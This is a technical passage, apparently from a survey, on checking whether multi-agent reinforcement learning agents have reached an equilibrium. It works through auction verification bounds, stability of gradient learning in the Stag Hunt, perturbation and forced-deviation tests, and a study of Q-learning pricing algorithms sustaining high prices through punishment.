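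The low bidder's average return was 0.2476 and the other two bidders' was 0.2466, a difference too small to show that any role is better. Asymmetric equilibria can be much less fair than this. In a single second-price auction, for example, it is an equilibrium for one bidder to bid the maximum and everyone else to bid zero, so the same bidder always wins and pays nothing.

Bidders that share one network all use the same policy, so a shared network could not have reached this asymmetric equilibrium. If designers intend the symmetric outcome, they need to specify it in their target, because the deviation gain can be low in both equilibria. In first-price auctions, separate networks converged approximately to the symmetric equilibrium.

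### Finite samples and jumping payoffs

A checker cannot use a limit theorem to decide how far to trust a calculation that stopped after a million simulations. Some earlier work on auctions came closer to providing a way to decide this. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) separates the search for an equilibrium from a slower verification step that bounds the gain from deviating for every possible valuation, including those between grid points. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information, where each agent's policy specifies what to do for everything it might privately know.

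The bound relies on a bidder's best possible expected profit being a convex function of its valuation. For a fixed bid, expected profit is a straight line in the valuation. The best possible profit is the highest of these lines at each valuation, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Suppose there are two bidders, valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival bids half its valuation. The best possible profit is 0.125 at a valuation of 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.6. At 0.55, it can therefore be at most their average, 0.1525, and the true figure is 0.15125.

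Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, object that this analysis leaves out errors from sampling and from the search for a best response at each grid point. Their bounds account for every approximation and hold for a stated number of samples. Computing the bounds requires only samples of the bidders' private information and bids.

A grid of bids could miss a profitable deviation because payoffs jump. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 earns nothing by bidding 0.499 against a rival bid of 0.5, but earns 0.299 by bidding 0.501. Pieroth and Sandholm deal with this through dispersion, which measures how widely the jumps are spread. Each simulated auction has a jump at the highest rival bid. If these jumps are scattered, a small change in the bid crosses only a few of them and barely changes the average payoff. If the rivals often bid exactly 0.5, many jumps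 coincide, and a tiny change in the bid can change the average payoff substantially.

A set of N payoff functions is (w, v)-dispersed if at most v of them jump within a distance w of any bid. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most L per unit of bid away from the jumps, moving the bid by w changes the average payoff by at most

$$\frac{N-v}{N}\,Lw + \frac{2v}{N}$$

With 10,000 simulated auctions, v = 50, w = 0.001 and L = 1, this is about 0.011, and nearly all of it comes from the jumps.

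To guarantee dispersion, Pieroth and Sandholm assume that valuations don't cluster too tightly and that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the valuation changes. These assumptions allow a bidder to bid half its valuation, which doubles the density of its bids by squeezing them into half the range. They rule out a bidder that makes the same bid for a whole range of valuations, because those bids are all concentrated at one point. Budget limits and minimum prices can cause this, so the theorem doesn't cover some realistic policies.

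If the bidders' private information is independent, the guarantee bounds the gain at every valuation separately, which is stronger than bounding the average gain. A bidder that could gain 0.5 at 1% of its valuations has an average gain of only 0.005, but it has a strong reason to change its bid when one of those valuations comes up.

The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose two bidders have uniform valuations between 0 and 1 and play the first-price equilibrium, in which each bids half its valuation. With a million samples, a grid within 0.0005 of every bid and 97% confidence, the terms for dispersion alone add up to about 0.16, nearly as much as each bidder's average profit of 1/6. With 100 million samples and a grid ten times finer, the terms fall to about 0.018. That many samples are feasible for a simple auction, but the bound still can't rule out gains much larger than the multi-stage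 verifier's estimates suggest. Those estimates, however, come with no guarantee at any particular grid size.

### When bidders' information is related

Companies bidding for an oil field may each have their own survey of it. A company that sees a promising survey should expect its rivals to have seen promising ones too. To find the company's best bid for a given survey result, a checker would ideally have many samples with exactly that result, but when results are continuous, no value comes up twice.

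Pieroth and Sandholm therefore divide each bidder's observations into segments and pool the samples within each one. The checker finds the best single bid for each segment. Pooling is reasonable if a bidder would expect roughly the same thing after any observation in the segment. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a first-price auction with n bidders, the error within a segment B is

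$$\tilde O\left(\tau_B + \frac{n + 1/(\kappa_B L)}{\sqrt{N_B}}\right)$$

The Õ means that the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Within the segment, τ_B is the largest total variation distance across both the rivals' observations and the bidder's own valuation, and N_B is the number of samples. κ_B caps the density of observations. For the bidding policies, L is the most an observation can change per unit change in the bid, so κ_B L caps how densely bids can cluster. The n appears because each additional rival adds possible jumps. The term 1/(κ_B L) comes from the grid spacing. The theorem uses a finer grid when bids cluster more, so tighter clustering increases computing time instead of loosening the bound.

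Narrower segments reduce τ_B but contain fewer samples. If a checker divides a million samples equally among 100 segments, each has 10,000, and the second term is ten times as large as it would be with all the samples together. Adding samples does not reduce τ_B, and Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge that τ_B can be hard to calculate. The bound concerns the average gain over all observations, so a few bad segments have little effect on it if the bidder's observations rarely fall in them.

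An earlier attempt at this problem failed. In 2019 Maria-Florina Balcan, Tuomas Sandholm and Ellen Vitercik published methods for estimating how much bidders could gain by misreporting their valuations. They included a guarantee for cases where bidders' private information is related, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm showed them it was wrong. The argument had ignored that a deviating bidder can base its bid on what it observes.

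Suppose a bidder sees "high" or "low" with equal probability. Raising its bid would gain 0.2 after "high" and lose 0.2 after "low". Raising it in both cases gains nothing on average, but raising it only after "high" gains 0.1 on average. A checker that considers only changes made in both cases would report that the bidder has no reason to deviate.

### Where verification becomes infeasible

For a finite game with complete information and an explicit payoff table, checking an equilibrium takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The checker compares each agent's current return with the return from each of its actions. Checking is much easier than finding an equilibrium, but the table grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each need about a million rows.

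Private information can make even checking hard. In some Bayesian games, checking is NP-hard even if the checker tolerates a constant error, according to a 2014 paper by Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou that Pieroth and colleagues cite. Auctions that sell many items at once show where the difficulty can come from, because rules that fit on a page may still create a huge number of cases to check. A bidder facing 20 items with ten possible bids on each has 10^20 combined bids to consider for a single set of valuations. If it has ten rivals with ten possible types each, it must also average over 10 billion combinations of types.

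Other hardness results concern finding equilibria. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues prove in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a first-price auction with discrete, correlated valuations has a pure equilibrium. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that finding even an approximate pure equilibrium can be NP-hard in two-player Bayesian games that have an exact one. Neither result means that checking a given candidate is hard. A checker may be able to confirm a good candidate produced by training, even though no efficient method could guarantee finding one.

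Particular games can still be checked despite the worst-case results, as the auctions above show. Grid size is the more immediate limit. If an action has d dimensions, with D grid points in each, and the game has T stages, the multi-stage verifier must follow D^(dT) histories from every starting state.

| Stages | Dimensions of each action | Grid points per dimension | Histories per starting state |
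|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

With two million starting states, the first row gives about 8 billion histories. Knowledge of the game can remove some branches, since a bidder that has already won no longer needs to bid. Signals increase the number of samples needed, because the agent may respond to everything it has seen and each cell needs enough samples of its own. The finite-sample bounds for auctions avoid multiple stages, but their complexity term can grow exponentially with the number of items. In a first-price auction of l items where bidders can bid on any bundle, the term is proportional to l × 2^l, which is 8 for two items and 10,240 for ten.

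This makes such a proof infeasible for most systems trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. A robot that sets several motors many times a second has too many action dimensions and too many stages. An agent that sees camera images has too many possible signals, and one that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

For such systems, a checker can still bound the gain from a smaller class of deviations. Suppose one trained agent could switch to any of 50 policies that the checker has fixed in advance, and returns lie between −1 and 1. By the Hoeffding formula above, running about 152,000 episodes with each of these policies and with the agent's current one is enough to estimate all 50 gains to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If the largest estimate is 0.01, then at the same confidence none of the 50 policies gains more than 0.03. The checker should report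 the list of policies with the bound, because a policy not on the list could gain much more.

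## Testing whether training would stay at the equilibrium

If every deviation gain is zero, no agent would benefit from changing its policy alone, but further training could still move the agents away. In Stag Hunt, every deviation gain is zero when both agents hunt stag with probability 3/4, yet plain policy gradient moves them away from this equilibrium after almost any small disturbance. This matters whenever agents keep learning after the test.

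### Why a near-zero gradient is weak evidence

Tiny updates, which developers often take as a sign that training has settled, can also come from saturated softmax policies. In the earlier example, agent 1 hunts stag 99.9% of the time and its partner hunts hare 99.9% of the time. The gradients on their scores are only about −0.003 and 0.001, yet agent 1 could gain 2.99 by always hunting hare.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive how fast a softmax policy moves. If x is the probability of one of two actions, α is the learning rate and ΔG is how much more that action earns than the other, then on average

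$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2\alpha\,x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G$$

One factor of x(1−x) comes from the gradient with respect to the scores, and the other from converting a change in the scores back into a change in probability. For the same difference in payoff, a policy at x = 0.999 changes about 60,000 times more slowly than one at x = 0.5.

If the policies are tables of probabilities, a checker can use a better measure. Giannou and colleagues prove that

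$$\delta_i(\pi) \ \le\ C\,\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,\langle \nabla_i V_i(\pi),\ \bar\pi_i - \pi_i\rangle$$

The maximum is the most agent i would gain by moving to another policy if its return kept changing at the current rate. C is the largest factor by which a change of joint policy can alter how often the agents visit a state. If one joint policy reaches a state in every episode and another reaches it in one episode out of a thousand, C is at least 1,000, and the real gain could be 1 when the first-order gain is only 0.001. The Stag Hunt has only one state, so C is 1, and the measure gives the correct value of 2.99 for the saturated pair. The raw gradient would also be misleading here, because at both-stag it is 1 for each agent instead of 0. Each agent's return would keep rising if its probability of hunting stag could exceed 1.

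The gradient does vanish at the mixed equilibrium. To see what happens nearby, a checker needs the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each agent's gradient changes with each parameter. In the Stag Hunt it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 4 and −4. Disturbances that move both agents the same way grow, and disturbances that move them in opposite directions die out. If both hunt stag with probability 0.751, each gradient is 0.004 and each deviation gain is about 0.001. With a step size of 0.1 the agents still reach both-stag in 17 updates. With a step size of 0.001 the same journey takes nearly 1,400, and for much of that time the run looks finished.

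Points like this, which attract in some directions and repel in others, are called saddles. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) prove in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that gradient learning with small enough steps converges to a strict saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume. Training from a random starting point will therefore almost surely not converge to any equilibrium of this kind, even if it starts very close to one.

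The same paper shows that learning can also settle at a point that is no equilibrium. Here is a numerical case of its construction. Agent 1 chooses a number x and agent 2 a number y, with returns

$$V_1 = -x^2 - 3xy \qquad V_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + xy$$

Both gradients are zero at x = y = 0. Agent 2 is at the worst point available to it and would gain 0.5 if it alone moved to y = 1. Yet training returns to this point from nearby. If y rises above zero, agent 1 quickly lowers x, and once x is negative, agent 2 gains by lowering y again. For two agents with one parameter each, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) gives a quick test: a point is stable if the Jacobian has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is −1 and the determinant is 1. A checker who tested only for a zero gradient and stability would certify a joint policy with a large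 deviation gain.

This cannot happen when policies are tables of probabilities, because Giannou and colleagues show that every first-order stationary policy is then a Nash equilibrium. That guarantee does not hold for continuous actions or neural networks.

Training may also never settle. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that gradient learning between two agents can follow the dynamics of the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook example of a system that cycles, and that gradient learning among three can follow those of the chaotic Lorenz system. Averaging the gradient over time would not reveal a cycle, because the parameters return to where they began after each full turn and the updates add up to zero.

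Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied agents that jointly steer a linear system, each minimizing a quadratic cost on the system's state and its own control effort. Policy gradient reliably solves the single-agent version. With several agents, every point of zero gradient is still a Nash equilibrium, but some of these equilibria are saddles. In their experiments, they easily generated two-agent games of this type, in which the agents ended up in cycles whose time average was not an equilibrium either.

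### What a stability guarantee says

Giannou and colleagues define stability through drift. Write v(π) for the gradients of all agents taken together. A Nash equilibrium π* is stable if

$$\langle v(\pi),\ \pi - \pi^*\rangle < 0$$

for every other joint policy π close enough to it. The inner product is negative when the update reduces the distance to π*, at least for small steps. A second-order stationary equilibrium satisfies a condition on the Jacobian at π* itself:

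$$(\pi-\pi^*)^\top J(\pi^*)\,(\pi-\pi^*) < 0 \quad\text{for all } \pi \ne \pi^*$$

This implies a stronger drift inequality: ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ is at most −μ‖π − π*‖² near π* for some μ > 0. At a strict equilibrium, where every agent plays a pure policy and any deviation lowers its payoff, the bound is −μ‖π − π*‖, which means a stronger pull toward π* at short distances.

They also state that strict equilibria are second-order stationary, but the Jacobian condition as printed does not hold at the both-stag equilibrium, which is strict. If the agents' probabilities of hunting hare are a and b, the left-hand side is 8ab, which is never negative. The drift inequality does hold at both-stag, and the convergence proof relies on that inequality, so the definition seems to be flawed in a way that doesn't affect the result. Shcherbinin and colleagues avoid the problem by using the drift inequality as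 their definition.

Three theorems cover policies stored as tables. The first is the local guarantee described earlier, under which a run that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with probability at least 1 − δ. The second gives convergence rates when the equilibrium is also second-order stationary. With unbiased gradients of bounded noise, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium can fall in proportion to 1/n after n episodes, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many episodes. With gradients that the agents estimate from their own rewards, the rate is 1/√n, and getting ten times closer takes ten thousand times as many. The third theorem shows that at a pure equilibrium, a modified rule reaches the exact policy after finitely many updates. This rule keeps a running total of all gradient steps and converts it into valid probabilities only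 when the agents need to act.

The δ matters even in a simple game. Suppose both Stag Hunt agents hunt stag with probability 0.9 and update after every episode using REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. An agent that hunts hare gets a gradient estimate of −3/0.1 = −30. With a step size of 0.1, its probability of hunting stag drops to 0, and it never tries stag again. If both hunt stag, both probabilities jump to 1. The run therefore ends at both-stag 81% of the time, although the true gradient favours stag throughout.

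Smaller steps raise that figure. Shcherbinin and colleagues restate the theorem more strongly, writing that a run starting in the right region converges "almost surely", but Giannou and colleagues don't prove this for noisy gradients.

### How much of the Stag Hunt the theory certifies

Let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag, and let a = 1 − p and b = 1 − q. The gradients are 4q − 3 = 1 − 4b and 4p − 3 = 1 − 4a, and the displacement from both-stag is (−a, −b). The drift is

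$$-a(1-4b) - b(1-4a) = -(a+b) + 8ab$$

Close to both-stag, a + b is larger than 8ab, so the drift is negative. The nearest other point with zero drift is a = b = 1/4, which is √2/4 ≈ 0.354 from both-stag, so the drift is negative everywhere else within that radius. Every small exact update in this region moves the agents closer to both-stag, so none can take them out of the region. The certified region is a quarter disc because probabilities can't exceed 1, and it covers 9.8% of the square of possible starting policies.

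The true basin is larger. The two gradients sum to 4(p + q) − 6, so p + q rises when it is above 1.5 and falls when it is below. Meanwhile, the gap between p and q shrinks. Every start with p + q above 1.5 therefore ends at both-stag. These starts form a triangle covering 12.5% of the square.

The theory certifies almost four-fifths of the basin here. The rest includes lopsided starts such as p = 0.55 and q = 0.98, where the sum is 1.53 but the distance from both-stag is 0.45.

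The inequality has to hold throughout the disc to certify anything. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.95, the drift is also negative, at −0.41. Agent 2 is moving away from stag faster than agent 1 is moving towards it, but agent 1 is twelve times as far from stag, so its movement contributes more to the drift. But p + q is only 1.35, and the run ends at both-hare.

### The same game with different parameters

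Neural policies output scores, and training changes the scores. In the Stag Hunt, let each agent have one score and a sigmoid (the two-action softmax) that turns it into a probability. The payoffs and the equilibria stay the same, but the probabilities now change at the rates

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2(4q-3) \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q^2(1-q)^2(4p-3)$$

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.95. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, they end at both-hare, as shown earlier, because p + q is only 1.45. With sigmoids, p rises at a rate of 0.05 while q falls at only 0.002, because agent 2 is nearly saturated. p passes 3/4 while q is still well above it, and from then on both probabilities rise until the agents reach both-stag.

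| Region of starting policies that leads to both-stag | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| Certified quarter disc, gradient on probabilities | 9.8% |
| Full basin, gradient on probabilities | 12.5% |
| Full basin, gradient on sigmoid scores | about 20% |

The last figure comes from solving the two rate equations for the boundary between the basins and measuring the area numerically. A basin therefore depends on the training rule and its parameters as well as on the game.

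The certificate also fails with the sigmoid. The sigmoid's output reaches 1 only when the score is infinite, so both-stag isn't a finite point in score space and has no ball around it to certify. Measuring distance in probabilities doesn't fully solve this. The drift near both-stag is then roughly −(a³ + b³), which is negative but, close enough to the equilibrium, smaller in size than any fixed positive multiple of a² + b². The equilibrium is therefore stable but doesn't satisfy the second-order drift inequality, and convergence is slow. With a step size of 0.1, reducing each agent's probability of hunting hare to 1% takes about a thousand updates.

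Without a ball, a checker can still certify that the probabilities p and q can only rise under exact gradients whenever both exceed 3/4. This region covers 6.25% of starting policies under either parametrisation.

### Adding a peer-learning correction

Shcherbinin and colleagues ask whether a different update could enlarge the region from which agents reach the target. They use Meta-MAPG, a method that accounts for how an agent's policy now will affect later learning, over a fixed number of anticipated updates. The update becomes

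$$F_\lambda(\phi) = v(\phi) + \lambda M(\phi)$$

where φ holds all the agents' parameters and λ sets the strength of the correction M. Part of M is an own-learning correction, for the effect on the agent's own later updates. The rest is a peer-learning correction, for the effect on everyone else's.

The Stag Hunt shows how the peer-learning part works. Suppose the agents adjust probabilities directly, and each anticipates one update by its partner with a step size of 0.1. If agent 1 raises p by a small amount, its partner's gradient rises by 4 times that amount and its partner's next q by 0.4 times. Each unit increase in q raises agent 1's payoff by 4p, so the correction is 1.6p for agent 1 and, by symmetry, 1.6q for agent 2. The correction pushes both agents further towards stag because each anticipates that its partner will follow.

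The theory depends on an alignment constant. Let J_M be the Jacobian of the correction at the target φ*. Then

$$\mu_M = -\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{J_M + J_M^\top}{2}\right)$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Averaging the matrix with its transpose removes rotation and leaves the part that changes distances. If μ_M is positive and λ small, Shcherbinin and colleagues claim three effects. The point where the update vanishes moves from φ* to a nearby φ*_λ, by a distance proportional to λ. The drift towards that new point is at most −½(μ + λμ_M) times the squared distance. And the certified radius becomes

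$$\rho_\lambda = \frac{\mu + \lambda\mu_M}{2L_\lambda}$$

where L_λ limits how fast the Jacobian of F_λ changes from place to place.

Because of the shift, leaving the correction on could hold the agents at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch it off once the agents have entered the target's certified region, or reduce its strength λ_n so that the sum of α_nλ_n over all later updates is finite, where α_n is the step size. Setting both α_n and λ_n to 1/n would meet this condition, but keeping λ constant would not. This leaves plain policy gradient. Their proof assumes that the agents stay in the region after the switch, so it covers only runs in which noise doesn't push them out.

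A checker should likewise evaluate the plain gradient v, with the correction off. A vanishing F_λ shows only that the two terms cancel.

### Where the argument falls short

μ_M measures whether the correction becomes more favourable as the agents move away from the target, not whether it points at the target, as the name "alignment" suggests. A correction can point at the target and still fail the alignment condition, as the Stag Hunt above shows. There, the correction pushes both agents towards stag from every start where they have any chance of hunting it. With λ = 1, it lowers the basin boundary from p + q = 1.5 to about 1.07, which enlarges the basin from 12.5% to 43% of the square. The certified quarter disc grows from 9.8% to 34%. But each diagonal entry of the correction's Jacobian is 1.6, so μ_M is −1.6 and the condition fails. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure μ_M in their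 experiments, and the cosines they report instead cannot replace it.

The proof also assumes that the target has finite parameters and that the plain gradient is zero there. At both-stag, the gradient is not zero if the parameters are probabilities, and the parameters are infinite if sigmoids produce the probabilities, so one assumption fails either way. The theory fits better when the game has continuous actions, or when training includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. With the bonus, though, the agents approach an equilibrium of the game that includes it, rather than of the original game.

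Even where the assumptions hold, two steps in the argument need more support. Shcherbinin and colleagues reason that the own-learning correction cannot drive entry into the basin because it vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, whereas the peer-learning correction need not vanish there. But μ_M depends on the correction's Jacobian, which can be large even where the correction is zero. For example, suppose a single agent has return −x²/2, so its plain gradient is −x. If it instead follows the gradient of its return after one anticipated update with a step size of 0.1, the update direction is −0.81x. The own-learning correction is the difference, 0.19x, which is zero at the optimum but has a slope of 0.19 there, so it weakens the pull toward the optimum by 19%. In the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the own-learning correction made no difference to success, which supports the claim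 better than the argument that the correction vanishes.

The other gap is between the certified region and the basin. The certified region is only a lower bound on the basin, so a correction can enlarge the region while shrinking the basin. In a one-parameter example, the plain update is v(x) = −x + x², the target is x = 0, and every start below 1 converges to it. Adding the correction M(x) = 2 − x, which has μ_M = 1, at strength λ = 0.05 increases the certified radius given by the formula from 0.25 to 0.2625, and the guaranteed drift holds throughout the new region. But the correction also moves the target to 0.106 and the edge of the basin from 1 down to 0.944, so starts between 0.944 and 1 that used to reach the target now diverge. The new certified region doesn't contain the old one either, because its centre has moved further than its radius has grown.

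The growth in the radius also depends on using the same L for both updates, as the proof does. A strongly curved correction raises L_λ, so the certified radius can shrink even when μ_M is positive. The final step, from a larger region to a higher basin-entry probability, leaves out runs that start outside the region and enter it later, which that probability also counts. Peer-learning corrections may still help, but a checker has to measure whether they do, because the alignment condition neither guarantees a larger basin nor is necessary for one.

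### Stability checks for large networks

A network with a million parameters has a Jacobian with a trillion entries, so nobody can write it out. A checker can still compute its effect on any chosen direction z from two gradient evaluations:

$$Jz \approx \frac{v(\phi + hz) - v(\phi - hz)}{2h}$$

for a small h. The product zᵀJz then shows whether disturbances along z start by growing or shrinking. By repeatedly applying such products, together with products of the transposed matrix, standard methods find the direction with the fastest growth. There is a precedent in generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fake data and another to detect it. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) analyses their training through the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian and introduces a tool for comparing rotation with attraction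 near a stationary point.

At a zero-gradient point with finite parameters, the symmetrised Jacobian gives a stricter test than the eigenvalues of J. If all eigenvalues of the symmetrised Jacobian are negative, each agent is also at a local maximum of its own return. This test rules out attractors like the one at x = y = 0, where one of those eigenvalues is about 1.3.

Neither test is very informative when the policies are pure or nearly pure. If the parameters are the agents' probabilities of hunting stag, the Stag Hunt's Jacobian is the same when both agents always hunt stag as it is at the unstable mixed equilibrium. If each probability is instead the sigmoid of a parameter, and both agents hunt stag 99.9% of the time, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about −0.001, which any realistic noise would hide.

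Noise is a serious problem for this method because dividing by 2h magnifies it. If single-episode gradients along z have a standard deviation of 1 and h is 0.01, estimating zᵀJz to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 500,000 episodes on each side. A larger h needs fewer episodes but averages zᵀJz over a wider region. Noise also biases the estimate of the symmetrised matrix's largest eigenvalue upwards, so a stable point may look unstable.

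Sampling the drift directly doesn't require second derivatives. The checker moves the joint policy by a random displacement of a chosen size, estimates the gradient there, and computes the inner product of the gradient and the displacement. In the Stag Hunt with probabilities as parameters, every valid displacement of size 0.3 from both-stag gives a negative drift. At size 0.4, about 35% give a positive drift, so ten random samples would almost certainly include one.

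Testing random displacements works less well in large networks. Suppose that one direction out of a million has a growth rate of 100 and all the others have a rate of −1. A random displacement has such a small component along the bad direction that its drift is practically always negative, while the Jacobian method would find the direction quickly. Sampling error matters most close to the equilibrium. Under the second-order inequality, halving the displacement cuts the guaranteed drift to a quarter but the noise only to half, so the checker needs four times as many episodes. Gradient estimates also get worse near pure policies. Giannou and colleagues' bound on the variance of REINFORCE is inversely proportional to the smallest action probability. Mixing in a share ε of random actions keeps the variance finite but introduces a bias of up to a constant multiple of ε.

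The most direct test is to disturb the agents and train them again:

1. Save the joint policy and record its action probabilities in a fixed set of situations.
2. Make each agent act at random some of the time, say in 5%, 10% or 20% of its decisions, and fit its network to this disturbed behaviour. Disturb agents one at a time and then together.
3. Resume plain training, with any peer-learning correction off and the learning rate at a level that visibly moved the policies earlier in training.
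4. After a number of updates fixed in advance, compare the action probabilities with the saved ones and measure the deviation gains again.
5. Repeat with many seeds, including runs that resume without any disturbance, and report the share that returned for each type and size of disturbance.

Disturbing the agents together is essential. In a Stag Hunt with probabilities as parameters, if one agent's probability of playing stag drops to 0.6 while the other's stays at 1, the agent recovers because the sum, 1.6, exceeds the threshold of 1.5. If both drop to 0.7, the sum is 1.4 and neither recovers. A checker who disturbed one agent at a time would greatly overestimate how large a disturbance both-stag is stable against.

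The outcome depends on the training rule here too. Suppose agent 1 drops to playing stag 1% of the time while its partner stays at 99.9%. If training updates the probabilities directly, both agents end up playing hare. If the probabilities are parameterized with sigmoids, both return to stag, because the partner's sigmoid is too saturated for it to react before agent 1 recovers. The partner still has an incentive to switch to hare, so this recovery is evidence only about the training rule.

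Saturation can also make agents seem stable when they are stuck. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that softmax policy gradient adapts poorly when the environment changes, and proposed a one-line change that bypasses the gradient through the softmax. In this section's opening example, a rule of this type with a step size of 0.1 would bring agent 1 from 99.9% stag to 50% in about 23 updates, while the ordinary rule would take more than three thousand. If the agents quickly move away from their current policies under the modified rule, those policies were stuck. But the modified rule has its own basins, so it can't replace plain training in the main test.

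The learning rate can affect which equilibrium agents reach, as well as how fast they learn. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied agents that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. Each agent estimates the value of its actions and gradually moves those estimates towards newly learned values. The learning rate, which sets how fast the estimates move, doesn't affect which joint policies are equilibria. But when a cooperative equilibrium and one of constant defection both exist, it changes the size of their basins. Slower updates can favour either equilibrium, depending on how much better each agent's best action is than its alternative. A test that resumes training at a different learning rate may therefore measure a different basin from the one that applied in the original run.

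The test needs undisturbed controls because noise makes some runs leave the equilibrium by chance. If 10% of the controls leave, then a loss of 12% after a small disturbance is little evidence that the disturbance had an effect. Noise can also favor the intended outcome. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Barfuss and Meylahn, in which learning from finite batches of experience roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation in the same game, compared with noise-free learning. Resuming training with larger batches to get cleaner results could therefore make a cooperative equilibrium look less stable than it was in training. The test should use the same batch size that developers will use.

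## Identifying the equilibrium from the agents' behaviour

Agents can have no profitable deviation and recover from a disturbance, yet still be playing the wrong equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a tester can identify the equilibrium from each player's probability of hunting stag. It is much harder to identify from a neural network's parameters, because different parameters can produce the same policy. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the policy, and a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings. Different equilibria can also give the same returns, as with the driving conventions and the cooperating Prisoner's Dilemma pairs described earlier. A tester therefore has to put the agents in situations where the candidate equilibria lead to different behaviour.

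### Forcing one defection

In a forced-deviation test, the tester makes one agent break the pattern and watches what follows:

1. Freeze the policies and let the agents play until their behaviour settles.
2. Force one agent to take a chosen action for one step, then return control to its policy.
3. Record what every agent does next, and whether the earlier behaviour comes back.
4. Compare the deviating agent's discounted return, from the forced step on, with its return in an undisturbed run. If the policies are random, average over many episodes.
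5. Repeat for each agent and for other deviations, including longer ones and ones that help the partner.

The table applies this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9. C means cooperate, D means defect, and agent 1's move is written first. Grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. In the last two rows, a defection leads both agents to defect for two rounds and then cooperate again.

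| Policy of both agents | Moves from the forced defection on | Agent 1's return | Agent 1's deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | DC, CC, CC, CC, … | 32 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 26.3 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | DC, DD, DD, DD, … | 14 | 0 |
| Punish every defection | DC, DD, DD, CC, … | 28.6 | 0 |
| Punish only the first defection | DC, DD, DD, CC, … | 28.6 | 13.2 |

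Without the forced move, all five pairs cooperate in every round and each agent's return is 30. The difference between them lies off the path, in states that the agents never visit. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and then, from the next round, the best return W that its partner's reaction allows. Cooperating is a best response only if

$$5 + 0.9\,W \le 30$$

which means that W can be at most 27.8. W is 50 against an unconditional cooperator, 27 against tit-for-tat and 10 against grim trigger. No log of normal play contains any information about W, because nobody defects in it.

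One forced defection is not always enough to find W. The last two pairs in the table respond to it identically, and in both the defection lowers agent 1's return by about 1.4. But if the partner punishes only the first defection, agent 1 can accept two bad rounds and then exploit the partner forever, for a return of 43.2. To rule this out, the tester has to search over everything the deviator might do next, either exactly or with a trained exploiter.

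Training also shapes off-path responses less than any other part of a policy, because agents stop visiting the states that follow a defection as they stop exploring. A network's output in those states is largely extrapolation, so a hostile response to a forced defection might be an accident rather than a punishment. Forcing a move that helps the partner is a useful control. If the partner reacts with the same hostility, its response is not specific to defection.

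### Punishment among pricing algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a forced deviation to find out why simulated sellers kept their prices high. Two firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so the game had 225 states. Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every state and updates one entry per period. The firms chose at random at first and gradually stopped exploring. A run counted as converged once neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

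Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar r - r^N}{r^M - r^N}$$

where r̄ is the average profit per firm after convergence, r^N is the profit at the one-period Nash equilibrium, and r^M is the profit if the firms priced like a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the setting they studied most closely, which they ran 1,000 times.

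Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however far the first firm had undercut it. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the deviating firm 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. When the forced cut was small, both firms then priced below the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

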